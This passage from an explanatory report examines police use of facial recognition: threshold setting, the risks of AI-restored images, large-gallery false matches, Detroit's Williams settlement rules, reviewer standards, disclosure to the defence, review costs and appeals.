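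NIST recommends setting the threshold for the group with the highest false alarm rate. A system usually cannot change its threshold according to who is in the photograph, so the stricter setting would reduce false alarms for everyone but also cause the system to miss more people from every group. Switching to an algorithm whose false alarm rates differ less between groups would avoid much of that increase in missed people. Neither change would equalise the number of false alarms between groups if police search for one group more often or hold more of its photographs.

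### Sharpened and restored images

An investigator with a poor-quality image may try to improve the image instead of the software. Some edits only make visible what the camera recorded. Brightening a dark frame can reveal a hairline, and several frames of the same person may each contain detail the others lack.

By contrast, software that restores a blurred face produces a face that fits the image, using patterns it learned from photographs of other people. Each pixel in a small image averages the light from a patch of the face. If a portrait of 100 by 100 pixels shrinks to 10 by 10, each new pixel replaces 100 old ones and the differences among them are lost, so a great many different faces would shrink to the same small picture.

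PULSE, a program that researchers at Duke University released in 2020, looked only for a realistic, sharp face that would match a blurred picture when shrunk, so the result could show a different person. When a user gave it a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama, it produced a white man's face that matched the pixels.

When a reviewer compares a restored face with a candidate, the eyelids or jaw may match even though the software added them. Such details come from other people's faces, so they are not evidence of who was in front of the camera. They may also make the reviewer more confident, because the picture now looks clear enough to compare.

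Restoration could still help a search find the right person. In NIST's video test, developers could restore frames inside their software, and Hom and colleagues scored only whether the software recognised the person, not how faithful the restored faces were. A high score in that test would therefore justify using the method to generate leads, but not showing the restored faces to a witness or a judge.

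### Mistakes that accurate software leaves in place

Even excellent software cannot find someone who is not in the gallery, and it may return the person's twin or an unusually close lookalike instead.

This risk grows with the size of the gallery. The US Department of Homeland Security holds more than 1.2 billion face images in databases that feed the Mobile Fortify app, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026). That is a hundred times the 12 million mugshots in NIST's test, although it counts images, not people, and one search may not cover them all. If a search did compare a face with every image separately, a false match rate of one in a billion would produce an average of 1.2 false matches per search. Reducing that to one false match in every hundred searches would require a rate of about one in 120 billion.

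When algorithms adjust their scores to avoid this growth, the scores no longer depend only on the two faces being compared. The same pair of photographs might match in one database and not in another, which makes the result harder for a reviewer or a court to interpret.

The stored record may also be wrong. If a man once gave the police his brother's name, a search may correctly find his photograph but return his brother's name. A reviewer who compares the two faces will rightly agree that they match, and the police may still arrest the wrong brother. Better software would make this error more likely, because it would find the photograph more often.

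Even a correct match with a correct record does not prove a crime. A man on a shop's security footage may be the thief, the next customer or a witness. The National Academies note that some harms grow as the technology improves, since accurate software makes it easy to track people who have done nothing wrong. A protester, for example, may be at less risk from a system that cannot recognise them.

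### Why repair takes time

Switching to a better algorithm takes longer than downloading an update, because even a new version from the same developer may score faces on a different scale, and the owner then has to choose a new threshold. Developers often recommend a threshold based on their own trials, but the people in those trials may differ from the people the agency will search for. NIST advises owners to obtain independent tests before deployment and then test the working system with large batches of searches.

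A useful local test needs photographs, taken by the agency's own cameras, of people whose identities are known, and collecting them is slow. Testing takes a long time even for NIST, which has years of practice. It published draft rules for its latest video test in January 2024, sent developers their final results in December and planned a public report for mid-2025. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025) reports that in the summer of 2025 NIST closed its main face-testing programmes until 8 September to update its computers and introduce new datasets.

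Contracts can also delay replacement. Grother lists the use of outdated algorithms as a risk and recommends regular upgrades and flexible procurement. An agency tied to one supplier for years may keep its software long after a competitor offers something better. If an upgrade changes the scores, reviewers will also have to relearn which scores are high.

The agency normally has to convert the gallery as well, since one company's software usually cannot read another's templates. NIST's video test allowed up to 1.5 seconds of processor time to turn one still photograph into a template. At that speed, a thousand processor cores could convert 1.2 billion images in three weeks. Finding the original photographs may be harder, especially if another agency owns them or an old system kept only the templates.

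When databases are connected, an agency may correct its own record while copies elsewhere stay wrong. NIST warns that removing a person may not be simple even within a single system if its search software arranges all the templates in one linked structure, as some fast software does. If police keep acquitted people's mugshots in their galleries, there may be no correction to pass on to other databases.

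Private collections are even harder to correct. Clearview AI gathered more than 30 billion images without asking the people in them. In 2022 Britain's data protection regulator ordered the company to delete its data on people living in Britain. Three other national authorities had already issued similar orders for their own residents. To comply fully, the company would need to know which faces belong to residents of the country, and a photograph often doesn't show where its subject lives.

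### Where software could replace the reviewer

Some people argue that wrongful arrests are a reason to distrust the human part of the system rather than the software. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics* makes this case from a *Washington Post* investigation. The newspaper obtained sufficiently detailed records from 23 American police departments and found that 15 had arrested people after a facial recognition match without any independent evidence. The article argues that algorithms have flaws but are more predictable than people and less likely to skip a step.

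The 15 departments are not a national sample, because many others shared no records or too little detail. The finding is still serious, and it is fair to blame the police. These departments did not look for other evidence, which face recognition software cannot do for them. More accurate software might encourage officers to skip this step more often.

The argument is much stronger for verification with good photographs. People tend to miss rare impostors in this task and can make accurate software less accurate by overruling it, as in Carragher and colleagues' experiment. NIST lists aircraft boarding and access control as uses where false alarms must be rare and people should seldom need to intervene. An airline would do better to assign staff to passengers the gate rejects, who need another way to prove their identity.

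It also matters whom a false match harms. In NIST's examples, an airline may carry a stowaway and a pharmacy may lose drugs to fraud, so each has a reason to set its threshold carefully. When a stadium or police force searches a watchlist, a false match harms a bystander. The same false match rate also causes far more harm in a crowd than at a boarding gate, where almost everyone is a genuine passenger.

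For police searches, the evidence supports giving software the more limited power to reject matches. In the London trial, similarity scores separated correct matches from wrong ones better than the officers did, and in Merino and colleagues' experiment, the software did better than people on all but the smallest faces. A police force could let software discard weak matches before a reviewer sees them, without using a high score to decide whom to arrest.

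## What effective review requires

The most detailed public rules for handling a face search match came out of a lawsuit. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Robert Williams $300,000 for his wrongful arrest and to change how its police use the technology (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024) contains the new rules. The city did not admit liability. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the police may not propose changes that weaken its protections before then.

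### The Detroit settlement

Detroit police may search only with a still image, and only to investigate a robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault, homicide or serious home invasion. The watch theft that led to Williams's arrest would not qualify.

Under the central rule, officers may not arrest anyone or request a warrant based only on a match, or on a match plus a line-up identification. They need "additional independent reliable evidence", such as DNA or phone records, and two commanding officers must approve the arrest or warrant request in writing. The approval form has tick boxes for the kinds of evidence found, and one is labelled "Witness Statements", so a careless commander could count a line-up identification as additional evidence.

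For the search, an examiner must refuse any image of unsuitable quality, but the rules set no measurable standard for this. If the examiner finds a likely candidate, another examiner and a supervisor must sign off. These checks are weakened because the examiner learns from the request what the crime was, and nothing stops the second examiner from learning the first one's conclusion before looking at the faces.

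The examiner then writes a report, which the detective must attach to any warrant request that names the person. The report shows the probe image before and after editing and lists its defects, such as poor light or a turned head. It also states how many other photographs of the same person are in the gallery and when they were taken. If the gallery holds six photographs of a man and the search returned only one, the software rated the other five less similar to the probe image. That counts somewhat against the match, although an old or badly lit photograph can also fail to appear. The report form has no space for the similarity score, the candidate's rank or the faces the examiner rejected.

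Before a photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence already points to the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person. An officer who does not know which photograph shows the suspect presents six or more photographs, one at a time, and records how confident the witness is. Nobody may tell the witness that software was involved.

The line-up also may not include the photograph that the search returned. This rule probably achieves little, because a lookalike still looks like the culprit in a different photograph. Officers cannot offset the resemblance by adding other lookalikes, since the rules tell them to avoid fillers who closely resemble the suspect. Requiring evidence before the line-up is therefore the more important protection. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls a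 line-up based only on a face search "rigged".

Detectives who use the technology must learn how a search works, how image quality affects it and why a match is not an identification. Officers without this training cannot request a search, and the stated penalty for breaking the policy is dismissal. But the training provisions do not require anyone to pass a face-comparison test.

Finally, the department had 180 days to audit its cases from February 2017 to August 2023. If auditors found an arrest or warrant that rested only on a match, or only on a match and a line-up, the police had to notify the prosecutor but not the person they had arrested.

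### What changed in Detroit

Detroit police made far fewer searches after the settlement. They submitted 115 requests in 2020, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to the local news site BridgeDetroit. The 2025 figure was 91 per cent lower than the 2023 figure, which implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits the new rules for the decline.

The share of searches that produced a lead also fell. It was 60 per cent in 2020, but the Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) lists only one lead from that year's nine searches. If the true rate were still 60 per cent, a result this low would happen by chance less than one time in 200. Examiners may have become stricter, or detectives may now use face search only when other methods have failed, and send worse pictures.

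These figures show that rules can reduce the use of face search, but not that the remaining matches are more accurate. The department has no data on how many searches led to arrests or convictions. It told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit of past cases but could not immediately provide a summary of the findings. Nobody has published an estimate of how many violent crimes went unsolved because detectives searched less, which would need to be weighed against any wrongful arrests avoided.

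Detroit's police department can also ask the Michigan State Police to run searches, and it says its reports include them. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police for their own count, the agency quoted $1,000 to produce the records.

### Professional roles and standards

The Detroit rules use the word "examiner" more loosely than professional standards do. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group, an international body of police forces and other agencies, and OSAC, which develops forensic standards in the United States, both distinguish three roles. An assessor makes a quick comparison, as a border officer does with a passport. A reviewer compares images more carefully, typically to produce an investigative lead. An examiner carries out a full forensic comparison that may be used as evidence in court. AAFS's *Factsheet for OSAC Proposed Standard 2022-S-0007, V2.0* describes assessment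 as the least rigorous of the three, and OSAC's training guide sets a different level of training for each role.

Distinguishing an assessment from an examination gives agencies a simple way to notice when they are relying on too little review. An officer who glances at two photographs on a phone has made an assessment, and should not treat it as an examination when deciding whether to detain someone.

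The standards offer less guidance on the influence of software. ASTM's *New Guide for Facial Comparison*, a draft for comparing faces by hand, does not address face recognition algorithms and sets no specific requirements for training, documentation or reporting. Other documents fill some of these gaps, including two on a list kept by NIST: a guide to the minimum documentation for a comparison and a list of facial features to compare, updated in 2026. In 2023 FISWG also sought comments on a guide to using investigative leads, according to Biometric Update's *Influential face biometrics group FISWG seeks feedback on 5 papers*. But a standard can recommend a practice before anyone has shown that it works. OSAC's *Evaluation into the validity of facial comparison training methods* (2023) lists the value of training as still needing research.

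### A procedure for one match

Suppose police want to search with a still from footage of a petrol station robbery. A case manager, who will not compare faces, first checks that the crime qualifies and that the picture is good enough. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties organisations, suggests asking where the image came from, why someone chose it, how old it is, and whether anything covers the face. The manager should also look for a better frame. If there is none and the face is only a few pixels wide, the manager refuses the search.

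The manager runs the search and gives the reviewer the original image and the candidates, but not the candidates' scores, their criminal records or the details of the crime. This is possible because someone other than the reviewer checks the request. Detroit's examiners both check requests and review candidates, so they cannot avoid learning about the crime. The reviewer can reject every candidate or answer "inconclusive".

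A second reviewer then judges the match separately. If the manager passed on only the matches that the first reviewer had accepted, the second reviewer would know the first answer from receiving the case, so the manager should also pass on some that the first reviewer rejected. Each reviewer records which features agree, which differ and which the image does not show, and the match becomes a lead only if both accept it.

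The investigator looks for independent evidence, including evidence that the suspect is innocent, before asking any witness to identify the suspect. Checking where the suspect was may take only a telephone call. If a line-up is still useful, an officer who does not know the suspect runs it. The warrant application describes the search, the defects in the image, any disagreement between the reviewers and any evidence that points away from the suspect. If someone later disproves the match, the force withdraws it and informs everyone who received it.

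The evidence for these steps is uneven.

| Step | Best available support | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse poor images | Experiments | Where to set the limit for police footage |
| Hide scores and case details | Experiments, with mixed results for scores | Whether it helps working reviewers |
| Get a separate second judgement | Experiment on the influence of labels, and arithmetic | How often both reviewers make the same mistake |
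| Write down reasons | Judgement only | Whether writing them changes any decisions |
| Find independent evidence before an arrest | Case reports | How many correct arrests it delays or prevents |
| Have an officer who does not know the suspect run the line-up | Case reports and general research on line-ups | It does not make a lookalike less similar |
| Tell the judge and the defence | Case reports and judgement | How often judges would refuse a warrant |
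| Correct mistakes quickly | Case reports, and one experiment with tax letters | Which deadlines agencies would meet |

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence. A police force that runs enough searches could test it by introducing it in randomly chosen districts, as Jharkhand did with its fingerprint scanners.

### Removing the match

Eurasia Review proposes testing an investigation by removing the software's suggested name from the file and asking what reliable evidence would still link the person to the offence. The reviewers' agreement does not count, because they looked at the same resemblance that the software found.

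The case against Jalil Richardson would fail this test, based on what is publicly known. In Robert Dillon's case, the remaining evidence pointed the other way.

Reviewers should not reject evidence as independent corroboration merely because police found it by following up the match. If the software names a man and police then find his fingerprint on the till, the print was there before the match and does not depend on what his face looks like. A line-up identification should not count as independent, because it depends on the same resemblance as the match.

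Independent evidence can still be weak. In the earlier worked example, one reviewer confirmed 318 true matches and 200 false ones. Suppose an investigator keeps only the suspects who live in the same city as the crime, as all the culprits and half of the innocent people do. That leaves 318 true matches and 100 false ones, so 24 per cent are still wrong. If the investigator instead required evidence that would fit only one innocent person in 100, such as a phone that was near the petrol station at the time, about two false matches would remain, or 0.6 per cent of the total. In reality, some culprits would leave no such trace, so the stricter requirement would also lose true matches.

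A rule that requires "independent evidence" but sets no standard for its strength could allow a bad arrest. Another useful check is to ask how many innocent people the same evidence would fit.

### Telling the defence

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Tybear Miles, whose prosecutors had opposed giving him details of a face search. The court held that prosecutors must disclose which face recognition tools police used and how police used them, even if the prosecution does not plan to mention the search at trial. Knapp (2026) reports in *New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* that police had searched with an Instagram profile picture linked to a murder suspect's nickname. The software returned several possible matches, and in one search it ranked other people above Miles. Witnesses later identified him in footage from before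 the shooting, but nobody identified him as the gunman.

The court reasoned that this information could help a defendant challenge the software, the investigation or the witnesses, or suggest that someone else committed the crime. A report like Detroit's, which leaves out the other candidates, would not be enough for that last purpose. The court still rejected automatic disclosure of all 13 categories of information that the earlier *Arteaga* decision had required, and it held that defendants who want the software's source code must first show a particular need for it.

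The timing of disclosure also matters, because many defendants may already have pleaded guilty if prosecutors disclose the search only as a trial approaches. Philip Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, told Insurance Journal (2024) that people charged after a match and a line-up often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. A search of arrest photographs tends to return people who have one.

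New Jersey's legislature has not yet set rules for reviewers. One pending bill, A-759, would have the attorney general study the accuracy of available software and recommend a statewide policy (Janoski, 2026, *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software*). The report would be due six months after the bill became law (BillTrack50, 2026), so a binding standard is not imminent. In Congress, a proposed moratorium would go further by stopping federal agencies from using biometric surveillance without explicit authorisation (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

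### What careful review costs

Police in Britain run about 25,000 searches a month on the national database. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every search, they would need about 16,700 hours a month (25,000 × 2 × 20 ÷ 60). At an assumed 130 hours of comparison work per person per month, that is 128 full-time reviewers. At an assumed £30 an hour, the reviews would cost £500,000 a month, or £20 per search. Some of this would not be new spending, since officers already review the results.

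Twenty minutes is a short time for a review. Forensic examiners took about 26 minutes per pair of faces on their professional test, and a search can return many candidates.

A force could save much of this time by screening. If one reviewer spent five minutes on each search rejecting the obviously wrong candidates, and a fifth of searches went on to the two full reviews, the total would fall to about 5,400 hours, or 42 people. If 60 per cent went on, as in Detroit in 2020, it would be about 12,100 hours. Screening would miss some true matches, but it would not put any innocent person at greater risk as long as every candidate who passes it still gets both full reviews.

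Cutting the time per review is more dangerous. If each reviewer had two minutes instead of 20, the force would need 13 people instead of 128, and the log would still contain two approvals for every match. A manager under pressure to save money could do this without breaking a two-reviewer rule. Examiners would lose much of their advantage, and reviewers might follow the software more readily. A force should therefore publish how long its reviews take as well as how many people sign them.

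Cost is a poor reason for a smaller force to forgo effective review. Two 20-minute reviews of each of Detroit's 115 searches in 2020 would have taken 77 hours and cost about $3,100, assuming $40 an hour. For the city's nine searches in 2025, they would have taken six hours. BridgeDetroit reports that the city had spent almost $2.4 million on face recognition technology by 2022. A small department may lack skilled reviewers, but it can use a shared service. In Michigan, for example, trained state examiners run searches for local police.

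Effective review is hard to fund because the police pay for it, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been wrongly accused. They usually don't know that a careful reviewer has spared them, so they cannot argue for the budget. Courts can correct this imbalance by awarding damages, but only slowly and only in cases that come to light. It would be more reliable for city councils and ministries to approve the software and the reviewers' salaries together, and to limit searches to the number that staff can review properly.

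Police searches still take far less time with automation, even with this much human work, so the objection that review defeats the purpose of automation is mostly wrong for them. Someone who compared one still with a million photographs, at a second each, would need 278 hours. The software reduces the photographs to a short list, which a person can then review in 40 minutes. The Michigan State Police make a similar point on their website, arguing that a ban would force examiners to analyse images manually.

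The objection is much stronger at passport gates and bank logins, which millions of people use and where nearly every match is genuine. Two 20-minute reviews of each traveller would cause unmanageable delays at an airport. A live alert in the street also leaves no time for a long comparison, so officers should keep the stop brief and check the person's identity before doing anything more serious.

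### Authority to refuse

Reviewers are of little use if they are penalised for refusing a match. Detroit's rules help by requiring examiners to refuse when the image is too poor and to tell the detective when they find no lead. The detective may still take the image to another unit or search a different database, so the refusal and the reasons for it should stay with the image, where the next reviewer and eventually the defence can see them.

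New Jersey bill S4075, which covers jobs and public benefits, is more explicit about reviewers' authority than most rules for police. According to Shore News Network's *New Jersey Wants to Outlaw AI Tools That Track Employee Productivity*, the bill would require reviewers to have enough training and authority to find errors and to revise or reject the software's output. It would also bar public agencies from basing benefits decisions "exclusively or determinatively" on an automated system. The word "determinatively" could close the gap that "solely" leaves in European law, because the ban would cover decisions that the software had in effect determined, even if an official had signed them.

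According to the National Law Review's *New Regulation on Employer Use of AI-Based Systems in Workplace*, the bill would also protect certain employees who refuse to follow an automated output they reasonably believe could cause harm. They would normally have to raise the problem with a supervisor first. A Senate committee approved the bill 5-0 in October 2026, but it is not yet law.

### Testing reviewers with known cases

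Detroit publishes the number of searches that produced no lead, which few police forces do. Its figures do not distinguish searches in which the software returned no plausible match from those in which an examiner rejected a close resemblance. Any rejection rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the rejected matches were correct.

Seeded test cases, which White and colleagues suggested hiding in the ordinary workload, solve this problem because the agency already knows the right answers. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometrics — Evaluation of examiner assisted biometric applications* (2015) covers performance testing of systems that rely on a human examiner, so measuring person and software together is well established. Detroit's rules also provide for random evaluations, but these check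 whether staff followed the policy, which an examiner could do perfectly while still being poor at comparing faces.

In the British example, reviewing each search twice means 50,000 reviews a month. Adding 2 per cent more as test cases would mean 1,000 extra reviews a month, taking about 330 hours. Each of the 128 reviewers would see about eight test cases a month, or 94 a year. If all 94 were false matches and a reviewer accepted 19, the measured error rate would be 20 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 29 per cent. A reviewer who made no mistakes on the test cases could still have a true error rate as high as about 3 per cent. A year of testing would therefore be enough to identify weak reviewers, but detecting small differences between good ones would take much longer.

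The test cases used to audit reviewers have to be realistic, so they should include the software's own false matches, with images as poor as those in real searches. They also need to include true matches, or the audit would reward reviewers who reject everything. Someone must remove the test cases before the results reach a detective, or the audit could lead to a wrongful arrest.

Test results also depend on keeping records long enough to compare them with later events. Detroit must keep its search log for only a year, but the arrest of Kimberlee Williams took almost five years to become public.

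### Appeals and correction

Even a good reviewer will make mistakes, so the person affected needs a way to get them corrected before they do much damage. If the penalty is a stopped payment or a closed account, the agency can often suspend the penalty while it hears the appeal.

A right of appeal offers less protection if the decision can take effect before the time to appeal runs out. Under S4075, employers would have to give workers at least 10 days' notice before an adverse decision took effect, but workers would have 30 days to examine the data and appeal. Unless another provision suspends the decision, someone could lose a job on the tenth day and file a timely appeal on the twenty-fifth. An agency that decides to stop benefits could avoid this problem by continuing to pay until the appeal ends, as long as the claimant files on time.

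If the agency suspends the penalty during an appeal, an impostor could also appeal and collect another month's money. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claimants who each receive $500 a month, and half are genuine. Paying everyone during a one-month appeal would give impostors up to $250,000, while stopping everyone's payments would withhold the same amount from genuine claimants, who may need it for rent. Continued payment is therefore easier to justify for a regular benefit than for a single large tax refund, which the government may never recover. The agency would have good reason to stop paying at once if it had strong independent evidence of fraud, such as a recent change of bank account that the real claimant denies making.

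Because an arrest cannot be suspended once it has happened, the suspect should have a chance to respond beforehand, unless there is a real danger that they will flee, hurt someone or destroy evidence. After an arrest, the police force that requested it should have a fixed time, perhaps two days, to check any alibi and compare the person in custody with the original footage. The length of the deadline is a matter of judgement, but a similar one could have shortened Angela Lipps's five months in jail.
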